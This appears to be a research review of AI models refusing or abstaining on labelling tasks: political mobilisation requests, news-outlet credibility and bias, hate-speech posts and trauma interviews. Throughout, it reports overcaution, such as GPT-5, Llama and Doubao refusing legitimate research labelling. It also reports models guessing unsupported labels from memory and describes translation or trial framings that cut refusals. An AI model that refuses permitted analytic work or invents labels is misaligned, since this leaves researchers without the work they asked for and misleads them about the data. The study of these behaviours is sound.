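For the rating task, the models had to label each request's "collective-action potential", meaning how far it involved organising or mobilising others, but they did not have to help with the organising. The researchers asked in Chinese, using one wording that asked for the potential directly and another that asked whether the request was about organising people. Putting 228 requests to four models in both wordings took 1,824 calls. Every call returned either a label or an explicit refusal, so technical errors can't explain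 the missing labels.

DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 never refused. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, refused 62 of its 432 political rating requests, or 14.4%. Almost all of these concerned mobilisation in China:

| Requests that Doubao had to label | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Organising others, in China | 61 of 72 (84.7%) |
| Writing alone, in China | 1 of 72 (1.4%) |
| Organising others, abroad or in an invented place | 0 of 144 |
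| Writing alone, abroad or in an invented place | 0 of 144 |
| Non-political activities | 0 of 24 |

Doubao's 61 refusals covered all 36 requests about organising people in China. It refused 25 in both wordings and 11 in only one, so rewording the question sometimes produced a label. Its refusals were stock sentences such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question". The study's results can't show whether a filter or the model itself produced them.

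Doubao's overall coverage of the political requests was 86%, which might be enough for someone sorting a large collection. But its coverage of requests about organising people in China was only 15%, so anyone studying Chinese petitions would lose most of the items they were looking for.

The other three models correctly labelled requests to write alone as non-mobilising in 617 of 648 cases (95.2%), and requests to organise others as mobilising in 647 of 648. The paper describes the requests to write alone as political criticism, but they can total 648 only if they also include the requests that supported the government. All four models labelled every non-political request correctly, including those that involved organising people.

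These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels. The task was fairly easy because the requests followed templates. Those about organising made it explicit that the citizen wanted to recruit others, while those about writing described one person working alone. The models could do worse on real news reports, which may combine criticism of a government with hints of a protest in the same paragraph.

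Liu, Yu and colleagues then checked whether each of the three models had helped with the requests it labelled non-mobilising, meaning that they were only about one person's writing. Of 618 such labels, 127 (20.6%) were for requests that the same model had refused. The share was 35.1% for DeepSeek, 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi.

This last figure combines labels from the Chinese-language task with refusals from an English-language one, because the researchers did not yet have the individual Chinese refusals in usable form. They expect the figure to change when they use the Chinese refusals instead. It could change a good deal, since the models' explicit refusals depended much less on the country when the requests for help were in Chinese. This problem doesn't affect the labels themselves or Doubao's refusals to give them, which all come from Chinese-language requests.

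### Why a model might decline

The probe rules out inability as the reason DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi refused requests they had labelled correctly, because the labels showed that they could distinguish one person's opinion piece from a campaign.

The researchers do not rule out that Doubao was unable to label requests about organising people in China, because it gave only 11 labels for the 72 rating requests. Inability seems unlikely, though, since Doubao labelled every request about organising people abroad or in an invented place, and the versions set in China differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

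Models may be cautious about claims they can't check. This explanation fits many of ChatGPT's unsure replies about headlines. It also fits *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), which found that larger models more often declined to rate little-known news outlets because they lacked knowledge of them. But it doesn't fit Doubao, because the researchers asked it what kind of activity a request described, and the answer was in the request.

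*Avoidance of political opinion.* Doubao's refusals don't fit a general reluctance to discuss politics. That reluctance would also have affected political requests from other countries, all of which Doubao labelled, and requests about a person writing alone on Chinese policy, half of which opposed the government. Doubao labelled all but one of those. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, did find that models often refused to say whether people should support or protest against particular governments and leaders. Those requests asked for the model's own opinion rather than a label, although a model might treat a label as an opinion too.

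*Restrictions on particular political subjects.* Of the four explanations, this one fits Doubao best, because its refusals depended on the combination of country and activity. The pattern resembles political scientists' descriptions of Chinese censorship, which has targeted posts that could lead to collective action more than criticism of the government. But the researchers observed only the models' behavior, so the study doesn't show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. The pattern could also come from the training data or from a developer's extra caution.

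An article about an American deep state would fall outside the category that Doubao refused, because it isn't about China and doesn't ask readers to organise. An article that accused a hidden network in Beijing and called on readers to gather outside a ministry would be much closer to that category. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether the American models Claude, GPT and Gemini would help with the political requests, but did not give them the labelling task. If one of those models refused to rate the deep-state article, a useful next step would be to change one thing at a time, starting with the country, then the phrase "deep state", and then the question, from "is this true?" to "does this allege a secret plot?"

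## Ratings of news outlets and articles: unwilling, uninformed or neutral

A reader who doubts the invented article "Who Runs the Country?" might ask a model whether the newspaper that printed it is credible and whether it leans left or right. If the model gives no score, it may be declining to judge anything political, or it may have no information about that paper. If it rates the paper "centre", the paper may be moderate, or the model may give that rating to most political material.

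Changing the request often shows whether a model is unwilling to rate an outlet, uninformed about it, or neutral by default. If the model lacks information, a few pages from the newspaper's website should be enough to get a score. If it avoids politics, the extra pages won't help, but the same question about a gardening magazine should get an answer. A neutral default is harder to detect, because the operator needs texts whose political lean people have already established and has to count how many the model puts in the middle.

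### Rating an outlet by its web address

For *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news outlets. The models received no articles, so the study tested their existing knowledge of each outlet. The researchers asked them to rate each outlet's credibility from 0 to 1, explain the score briefly, and return −1 if they had no knowledge of the site. A first version of the study appeared in 2023, and the nine-model version in 2025.

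The −1 answers that Yang and Menczer describe as refusals are abstentions, because the prompt defined −1 as a lack of knowledge. Real refusals had little chance of appearing in the results, because the researchers turned off Google's safety filters and reran any query that produced an error until they got the output they wanted.

Only 3,077 of the outlets (40.9%) received a score from all nine models. Every model abstained more often on less popular outlets. Among models from the same company, the larger ones abstained more and the smaller ones made more errors, such as confusing one organisation with another.

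Abstaining can be better than giving a score, as the ratings of aldf.com, the address of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, show. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash abstained by returning −1. The other six models gave scores that looked usable but were for the wrong organisation. Five gave 0.8 or 1 to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and o1-mini gave 0.7 to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation". Larger models didn't always do better, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the six while the smaller Flash abstained.

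The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Across the outlets that every model scored, the models had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with human experts. Models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a score is right.

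These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the coverage figures are outdated. A current model with web search could look up aldf.com.

### The outlets GPT-4 left unlabelled

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, asked a similar question about political bias. They had a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 label 5,877 outlets from their web addresses, using seven labels from "far-left" through "no bias" to "far-right". Again, the model could return −1 if it did not know the site. They compared its labels with those of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose reviewers rate outlets for bias and factual reporting.

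GPT-4 labelled 1,975 outlets (33.6%) and left the other two thirds unlabelled. Where it did give a label, its ordering of outlets from left to right matched MBFC's closely, with a correlation of 0.89. Popularity and political stance both predicted which outlets it would leave out:

| Outlets | Number | Left unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 1,413 | 93.3% |
| Second quarter | 1,487 | 73.4% |
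| Third quarter | 1,454 | 66.3% |
| Most popular quarter | 1,466 | 32.3% |
| Centre, centre-left and centre-right | 4,159 | 74.6% |
| Left and far-left | 556 | 39.0% |
| Right and far-right | 1,162 | 50.2% |

Stance had an even stronger effect among equally popular outlets. In the researchers' regression, the odds of GPT-4 leaving an outlet unlabelled were about one-ninth as high for left-wing outlets as for centrist ones, and about one twenty-fifth as high for right-wing outlets as for centrist ones.

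A lack of information explains this pattern better than reluctance to discuss politics does. A model avoiding controversy would presumably leave far-right outlets unlabelled most often and unbiased ones least often, but GPT-4 did the opposite. It may have had less information about moderate outlets because people write a great deal about the politics of partisan websites and very little about those of moderate local papers. GPT-4 left 81% of newspapers unlabelled but only 22% of magazines. It may also have treated a lack of evidence of bias as a lack of knowledge about the outlet, even though "no bias" was one of the permitted labels.

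Hernandes and Corsi then reran 50 of the unlabelled outlets and asked GPT-4 for a reason as well. It labelled only two and cited a lack of information for the other 48. Asking for an explanation may make more difference in other tasks.

The reasons GPT-4 gave are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompt had already defined −1 as having no knowledge. A model that returned −1 for any other reason would still have been likely to repeat that definition. Five of the 48 outlets were among the most popular quarter, including the news site WalesOnline. This could be checked by asking the model in a separate conversation what WalesOnline is. If it could describe the site's owner, readership and politics, "no information" would not be the real reason.

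A researcher who used only the outlets that GPT-4 labelled would also overestimate how polarised the press is. By MBFC's ratings, 71% of the full list was centrist, compared with 54% of the outlets GPT-4 labelled.

### When the prompt leaves little room to abstain

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested much better-known outlets, 27 from the United States and 20 from Germany. The list included the BBC, Fox News and *Der Spiegel*. They sent 7,520 prompts to each of three models that anyone can download, asking for exactly one label from the scale and a short reason. Five of the study's six scales had no "don't know" option. The sixth, for the trustworthiness of American outlets, came from a YouGov survey in which respondents could answer "Don't know".

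Llama 3.3 70B returned a valid label every time, and Mixtral 8x7B did so in 98.9% of cases. Most of Mixtral's failures were malformed output, such as a label that wasn't on the scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at first returned valid labels in 91.3% of cases, which left about 650 missing. The model declined to answer in all of these cases, sometimes because it lacked knowledge and sometimes because of its safety training. Most of the scales had no label for "no knowledge", so a model without information usually had to guess or decline in its own words.

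The researchers sent each prompt ten times, and gpt-oss-120b failed to produce any valid label for an outlet in only five cases. If a model labels *Der Spiegel* on the fourth attempt, it probably had some information about it on the first three, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the missing labels. But a late label could also be a guess. Valid labels were more common with English prompts (93.6% of cases) than with German ones (89.0%).

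The models' labels agreed well with MBFC's, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. Some of that agreement may come from memory. gpt-oss-120b mentioned MBFC or AllSides, another organisation that rates media bias, in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama occasionally did the same. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the models evaluated the outlets or recalled published ratings.

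In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable or unreliable. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. GPT-4o mini also rejected 33% of the outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with others.

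The models also had to list the words on each homepage that had decided their judgement. For unreliable outlets, the most frequent words included "deep state", "trump", "biden" and "fake news". In this study, the models cited "deep state" as a reason for a low rating, and the phrase did not stop them from rating. That doesn't prove the phrase lowered the rating, since homepages that use it may have other features of unreliable sites.

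The models had only two labels to choose from, with no middle option, and they tended to label doubtful outlets unreliable. Among outlets that MBFC rates as having "medium" credibility, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them almost evenly. Not all of this is the models' error. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) explains that MBFC's credibility score combines factual reporting with political bias, web traffic and a score for freedom in the outlet's country. An outlet can therefore lose points for being partisan even if its reporting is accurate.

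### Articles that come out as centrist

When a model reads a whole article, it depends less on knowing about the outlet, so a middle rating needs another explanation. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues had nine models label 12,000 political news articles "left", "center" or "right" in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026). The sample contained equal numbers of each according to AllSides, so random guessing would get about a third right.

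The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 48.0% right, and GPT-5 got 47.5%. Ministral 3 got 33.5%, no better than chance. All the closed models (those available only through a company's service) chose "center" too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so less than the other closed models, which helps explain their higher scores.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models favour cautious, centrist answers. They didn't test this, for example by comparing the same model before and after safety training. A model might instead choose "center" because it can't detect subtle bias, or because most of the news in its training data was not openly partisan. AllSides' labels are also broad, and human readers often disagree about bias. Some articles labelled "left" may be routine reports that a careful reader would call neutral.

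In a second part of the study, the models were asked to summarise 1,000 articles from a left-wing, right-wing or centrist perspective, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the results. It rated many of the summaries meant to lean left or right as "center". It rated 61% of Claude's right-wing summaries as right-wing, but only 7% of those by Qwen 3, a smaller open model. However, Gemini 3 Pro was one of the closed models that had overused "center" when rating articles, so some of the summaries may have been more partisan than its ratings suggest.

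Rogers and Zhang (2025) at the University of Amsterdam looked for a direct link between safety training and neutral ratings in *A bias towards neutrality?* They began with more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo. GPT-3.5 summarised the posts as short narratives and labelled each one pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Subject experts then corrected the labels they thought were wrong, mostly changing "neutral" to "pro-Russian".

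The researchers next gave the same task to four open models whose caution they had already measured in a writing test about stereotypes. That test counted how often the models refused to complete questions such as "Why are old women...". Llama 2 refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon. All four labelled most of the Weibo posts about the war as neutral, and the number of neutral labels followed the same order, from Llama 2 with the most to Falcon with the fewest.

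The matching order is suggestive, but with only four models, two unrelated rankings would still match one time in 24. The models also differed little in neutrality, although they differed greatly in how often they refused. Falcon, which often completed the stereotypes offensively, was almost as neutral about the war as Llama 2. If safety training were the main cause, Falcon should have taken sides much more often.

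The prompt may explain part of the result, because it defined a neutral narrative as one that gives factual updates without assigning blame. A post reporting that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy fits that definition, but the experts called it pro-Russian because they recognised a theme of Russian propaganda. In other cases the models misread the post rather than choosing the neutral label. One post told of a British man who left his family for a Ukrainian refugee. The experts thought the story stigmatised refugees, but Mistral and Falcon labelled it pro-Ukrainian.

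### Labels from memory

A model can also give a definite label when the text contains no evidence for one. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this in October 2026 with the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about ordinary lives, put a famous name into each, and asked three models for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot_determine" otherwise. For comparison, they also used the same texts with made-up names.

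In one text, a person called Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew a few vegetables. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the person's occupation as entertainment, because the real Sheryl Crow is a well-known singer. In texts that gave no relevant facts, the model supplied the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never did this for the made-up names.

Of the 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the famous person. Wang and Song call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid" because the task was to record what the text stated, and the text didn't state an occupation. Checking the labels against an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem, because nearly all of them would pass.

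Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot_determine" every time for occupation, age and country, even though Claude recognised 93% of the names and Gemini 99% when the researchers asked about them directly. They abstained because the text lacked evidence, while GPT-4's −1 answers supposedly reflected a lack of knowledge. When a text contradicted the famous person's real details, all three models followed the text.

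Some instructions increased the guessing. Warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 25.7%, and offering a bonus for every answer other than "cannot_determine" raised it to 29.3%. Replacing the name with "[PERSON]" eliminated these labels, as did warning that the person might only share a name with someone famous.

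The researchers also asked for a score from 1 to 10 for leadership potential, based on notes that mentioned only an applicant's hobbies. Claude gave almost everyone a 5, Gemini gave most people a 1, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.7. Because the notes supported no definite score, Claude's 5 works more like an abstention than a neutral default in the strict sense. But anyone reading the table would think the 5 meant an average applicant and Gemini's 1 a very poor one.

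Wang and Song studied people and didn't ask about political views, but the same problem could arise with news, since an article usually carries its outlet's name. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read both images and text have built-in judgements about the credibility of news brands, though it covered only eight outlets. If "Who Runs the Country?" appeared under a respected newspaper's name, a model asked whether the article cites evidence might be more likely to say yes because of the newspaper's reputation. Removing the name before asking would prevent that.

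### When abstaining is the right answer

The case for letting models abstain is strongest for obscure outlets. Hernandes and Corsi argue that a model that can answer "I do not know" is more trustworthy than one that invents a rating, provided that researchers keep track of the missing ratings. Yang and Menczer add that people searching for misinformation often encounter sites that models have little information about. Forcing a model to rate such a site could give the site undeserved credibility.

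The objection is that models abstain where ratings would be most useful. Readers can already find several professional ratings of *The New York Times*, but few or none of a small-town paper, and GPT-4 left 93% of the least popular outlets unrated. Encouraging caution can also cause needless abstentions. In Wang and Song's study, the warning about shared names raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of abstention on a person's gender from 8.0% to 11.2% in cases where the text made the gender clear.

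The operator can resolve much of this disagreement by deciding what the label should measure. For someone asking a chatbot whether a newspaper is credible, a correct answer drawn from the model's training data is useful. But when the task is to record what an article states, the model should use only the article and abstain if it doesn't contain the answer.

When information is missing, the operator can sometimes supply it or ask narrower questions. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025, *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*) turned professional fact-checkers' criteria for outlets into separate prompts, then combined the answers into a rating. If an answer is missing, the operator at least knows which criterion it concerned and can have a person assess it.

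## Hateful and violent text that a model will not label

When a moderator asks a model to label a hateful post, the model usually has the information it needs. But the slur or threat in the post may itself trigger a refusal, so the model may refuse most often on the posts the platform most wants to catch.

An overall refusal rate can hide such losses, as it did with Doubao. Suppose a platform submits 10,000 posts, 200 of them hateful, and the model refuses 100 of the hateful posts and 98 of the others. The refusal rate is just under 2%, but half of the hateful posts have no label.

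### The posts GPT-5 refused to label

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on posts that pair an image with a short text. Some were real tweets, and others combined real images with captions that language models had written or reworded. Human annotators gave each post one of six labels: not hateful, racist, sexist, homophobic, hateful towards a religion, or hateful in some other way. The researchers then asked nine general-purpose models to label 1,178 of the posts. The prompt called the model "an expert AI safety classifier" and defined hate speech, so the purpose of the request was clear.

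GPT-5 refused to label 261 posts, or 22.2%. None of the other eight models refused more than four, and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused none. The results were similar when the models only had to decide whether a post was hateful: GPT-5 refused 259, and no other model refused more than eight. These counts don't separate platform blocks from refusals that GPT-5 wrote itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 1,178 posts, but it blocked every attempt by Lipphardt and colleagues to have it judge chatbots' answers for signs of moderation. A model's record on one rating task may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle another, even when both involve hateful material.

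The collection also records whether each post's text and image are hateful on their own, so GPT-5's refusals can be broken down by kind of post. The last column shows its refusals after the researchers recast the task as a trial.

| Kind of post | Posts | Refused, plain request | Refused, trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hateful in it | 361 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Hateful text or image, but harmless as a whole | 355 | 108 (30.4%) | 24 (6.8%) |
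| Hateful text or image, and hateful as a whole | 359 | 118 (32.9%) | 39 (10.9%) |
| Harmless text and image, but hateful together | 103 | 34 (33.0%) | 13 (12.6%) |

GPT-5 refused 152 of the 462 hateful posts (32.9%) and 109 of the 716 harmless ones (15.2%). Nearly all of the harmless posts it refused contained something hateful that the rest of the post condemned, joked about or otherwise made harmless. The refusal rate was highest for harmless posts whose text and image each looked hateful on their own, with 44 of 66 refused.

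If an operator had treated each refusal as a sign of hate and removed the post, this collection would have lost 109 harmless posts along with the 152 hateful ones. Some of the harmless posts quoted hatred in order to object to it.

Sun and colleagues blame sensitive keywords and images for many of the refusals. Wording does seem to have mattered, since GPT-5 refused about 40% of the posts whose text was hateful on its own and about 8% of the rest. But keywords can't easily explain the refusals in the last row of the table, where the posts relied on stereotypes and metaphors and neither the text nor the image was openly hateful. GPT-5 refused a third of these posts and almost none of the entirely harmless ones, so it (or a filter around it) probably detected the hateful meaning. In such cases the system may have found what the moderator was looking for and then withheld the label.

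The refusals also change how GPT-5 compares with other models. Sun and colleagues left refused posts out of their accuracy scores, which gave GPT-5 the best score of the nine models on the plain request, 80.5% compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 labelled only 917 posts, 738 of them correctly. GPT-4o labelled every post and got 876 right, so a platform that needed a label for each post would have done better with the older model.

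A model that labels everything can mislabel harmless posts. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 36% of the harmless posts in which either the text or the image, but not both, was hateful. When one user shared a meme threatening transgender people and called it "violence wrapped in hate speech", GPT-4o labelled the post homophobic.

### Turning the rating into a trial

For the second test, Sun and colleagues divided the work between two models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus acted as both the prosecutor, listing possible signs of hate, and the defender, looking for evidence of an innocent meaning. GPT-5 acted as the judge, reading the post and the arguments before giving a verdict. Openly hateful posts got one round of arguments, while subtler ones got up to three. If the prosecutor found nothing, the post counted as harmless and never reached GPT-5.

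GPT-5's refusals fell from 261 to 77 of the 1,178 posts (6.5%). Its accuracy on the posts it labelled rose from 80.5% to 86.9%. Because it also labelled more posts, the share of all posts it labelled correctly rose more, from 62.6% to 81.2%.

The researchers offer two explanations for the drop in refusals. The defender may give GPT-5 an innocent reading that makes the post seem safe to discuss. GPT-5 also weighs evidence that someone else has set out, which may seem less like producing hateful text. The first explanation fits the results for posts in which only the text was hateful and the overall meaning was harmless, where refusals fell from 46 to 4. When the text, image and overall meaning were all hateful, there was no good defence to make, and refusals fell by a smaller proportion, from 79 to 34.

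However, the trial gave GPT-5 a new role, new instructions and a second model's analysis of the post all at once, so the result doesn't show that an operator could get the same improvement by adding "weigh the evidence" to an ordinary prompt. Posts that never reached GPT-5 explain little of the drop in refusals, because the prosecutor dismissed only posts with nothing hateful in them, and GPT-5 had refused just one of those in the first test.

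A second model can also add refusals. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and both Gemini models refused nothing on the plain request, but each had six refusals in the trial. Qwen3-VL-Plus failed to process six posts because of API restrictions, which probably explains all six refusals for each model. A trial can't increase the number of posts labeled by a model that already labels everything, though it may still make the labels more accurate.

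### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

Violent material can cause refusals even when nobody in it is attacking anyone. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked models to "code" interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings or other violent injuries in the Washington, DC, area. In social science, coding means labelling passages with themes such as "substance use" or "feelings on retaliation". The models had to come up with the labels themselves instead of choosing from a list.

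Two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, refused an average of 44% of requests per run in 118 test runs that used different prompts and ways of dividing the interviews. The rate varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

The models most often refused on the grounds that the descriptions of gun violence were too graphic. Some refused to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", and others refused to "sexualize or objectify" survivors. The men interviewed also used a racial slur, though not as an insult, and the models almost always refused text that contained it. Many prompts described the task as analyzing interviews to understand survivors' experiences, but the models still refused.

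Zhu and colleagues sorted the stated reasons by searching the refusals for keywords, so their breakdown is approximate. For example, they counted a refusal containing "individual" as citing privacy and one containing "war" as citing violence.

For some of the men, the refusals removed up to 65% of what they had described. The losses were probably not random, because passages about sexual activity and race, both central to the original research, often led to refusals. Anyone who counted themes in the remaining material could wrongly conclude that survivors rarely talked about these subjects.

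Runs with more refusals were not noticeably worse at matching the human coders' themes, and the best run of each model captured all 11 of the humans' main themes. The refusals may have done little harm by this measure because a theme that comes up repeatedly can still be found when many passages are missing. But the test was also lenient. The best runs produced about 3,000 and 7,000 themes, and a computer counted a match whenever two phrases were similar enough in meaning. The larger model's closest match for "sexual activity" was "leisure activities".

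The human coders read everything, taking an average of 12 hours each. Larger models might have refused less, and both Llama models date from 2024. Zhu and colleagues chose small models partly because their computing power was limited, and ran them on university servers to protect the men's privacy. Researchers with similarly confidential material may not be allowed to send it to the commercial model that refuses least.

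### Refusing to clean up a hateful post

Much of the other evidence on hateful text concerns rewriting. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to "detoxify" posts by removing the abuse while keeping the meaning. Like a moderator, the user supplies hateful text and wants to reduce its harm. But detoxifying is a writing task, and a model might reasonably refuse to write a polite version of a racist claim but still be willing to label the original as racist.

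The posts came from three English datasets, and the refusal rates depended on both the model and the dataset:

| Dataset | Posts, approximately | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20,000 | 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) | 16.9% (Mistral) |
| ParaDetox | 15,000 | 3.7% (Mixtral) | 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| HateXplain | 12,000 | Not stated | 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain causes more refusals because its posts name more social groups. Swear words seem to matter less, since only about 20% of refused HateXplain posts contained one.

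These rates are higher than they would be under a strict definition of refusal, because Im and colleagues also counted replies that rewrote the post but added moral advice. A user could delete the advice and still use the rewritten post. Another model, Phi-4, classified replies as refusals or non-refusals. In a check of 200 replies, its labels matched one human annotator's 83.5% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 94.5% of the time.

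To find out which subjects caused the most refusals, the researchers compared each subject's share of the refused posts with its share of all posts:

bias ratio = share of refused posts ÷ share of all posts

A ratio of 1 means that models refused posts about a subject as often as expected. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, compared with 0.81 for gender and sex. At a ratio of 1.36, if political ideology were the subject of 10% of all posts, it would be the subject of about 13.6% of refused posts.

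Every post in the study was abusive or offensive, so the figure for political ideology doesn't show that models avoid politics in general. It covers posts that insult people for their politics, which the invented article about the deep state doesn't do. The ratios also don't adjust for how abusive the posts were. Models tended to refuse the more toxic posts, so nationality could have a high ratio partly because posts about it were more toxic.

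Political ideology was also over-represented among refusals in most of the five other languages the researchers tested. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.44% for GPT-4o mini on Chinese posts to more than 40% for Gemma 2 9B on Spanish ones. Each language had its own dataset, so the posts may explain some of this difference.

Because models refused less often in Chinese, Im and colleagues tried using translation to avoid refusals. They translated the HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them, and translated the results back into English. Refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. This would be a risky way to get labels, though, because translation can soften an insult or lose a pun that the label may depend on. The researchers suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising harmful Chinese text.

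Refusals to edit hateful posts have also affected research on other subjects. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit people's social media posts, and some models refused when a post contained hate speech. To find these refusals, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each reply could itself be a social media post. They asked twice and counted the reply as a refusal if either answer was no. This catches more refusals than asking once, but it also wrongly discards more valid edits.

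### Whether less safety-trained models label better

An operator who keeps getting refusals might switch to an "uncensored" model, which has little safety training. It should refuse less, but its labels may be worse. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared uncensored models with more safety-trained ones on hate speech. The safety-trained models reached 69.0% "strict accuracy" and the uncensored ones 64.1%.

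The abstract doesn't define "strict", and the meaning of the gap depends on how the measure treats refusals. If refusals count as errors, the safety-trained models scored higher despite any refusals. If refusals are excluded, those models scored higher only on the posts they labeled. In that case, refusing just over 7% of posts would erase their lead in the share of all submitted posts labeled correctly, assuming the uncensored models refused none.

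The size of the gap is also uncertain. In a preprint of the same study, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported a score of 78.7% for the safety-trained models, almost ten points higher than in the published version. The uncensored models' score was the same in both, so the safety-trained models' lead shrank from 14.6 points in the preprint to 4.9 in the published version.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against crediting the remaining lead to safety training alone. They compared models as people use them, and describe the difference as one of "censorship-as-deployed". The two kinds of model can also differ in other ways, such as size and training data. A fairer test would compare copies of one model that differ only in safety training.

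The study gives another reason to be careful with uncensored models, which changed their labels more when the researchers had models play characters with particular political views. That could be a problem for a platform whose prompt describes the rater or the audience in political terms. Both kinds of model did badly with irony and were less accurate for some targeted groups than for others. They also expressed too much confidence in their labels, so an operator can't rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

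Newer models can also label posts poorly. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had a recall of about 0.45 for identity attacks, so they missed more than half of the posts that should have had that label. Recall alone doesn't show how many of the misses were refusals.

The wording of the policy can also change which label is correct. Under one policy in that study, a post is unsafe if offensive expressions are explicit, repeated or dominant, while under another the test is harmful intent. A post that repeatedly quotes slurs in order to condemn them could be unsafe under the first policy and safe under the second. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that they gave different verdicts on whether identical posts were hateful.

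## How refusal rates differ between models and versions

GPT-5 refused to label 22% of the hateful posts it received, while eight other models refused almost none. Models also differ on political material, but most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as repeating an article, writing a protest flyer or answering a question. Liu and colleagues warn that even within their own study, the rate at which Doubao refused to label political requests isn't comparable with the rates at which models refused to help with them. The figures still show how much models differ on the same request, and whether a model that answers in August still answers in September.

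### Repeating Wikipedia articles

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that sends the same requests to several models every two weeks. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia articles on these topics and also translated them into Chinese.

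Each request consisted of the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of an article. The model didn't have to judge, summarise or defend anything. This is nearer to writing than to rating, because the model has to reproduce the whole article. The researchers also sent the articles, with no instruction, to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a moderation classifier that checks text for violence, hatred, sexual content and other harms. These are the averages for the summer of 2025:

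| System | All articles | Articles on sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% refused | 4.9% refused |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% refused | 0.4% refused |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% refused | 31.4% refused |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% refused | 30.5% refused |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% flagged | 5.2% flagged |

The endpoint is a rater, and its 2.4% is the share of articles it labelled as harmful, not a refusal rate. Many of these labels look wrong. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the labels, and the flagged material included articles about police dramas and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

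DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was close to the average of the two GPT models, but it refused almost a third of the articles on sensitive Chinese topics. It also behaved more consistently than GPT-4.1. Over several rounds of requests, DeepSeek repeated seven English articles in some rounds and refused them in others, while GPT-4.1 did this with 173. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were error messages that read "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter that applies fixed rules. GPT-4.1 wrote its refusals in prose.

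The refusal rates leave out replies that avoid the task without openly declining it. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the article on Taiwan. In April it instead replied with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", and the researchers did not count this as a refusal.

### The reasons the models gave

Dai and colleagues sorted the explanations in the models' refusals into four kinds:

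- *Length.* GPT-4.1 called it "not practical" to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China.
- *Content policy.* GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups.
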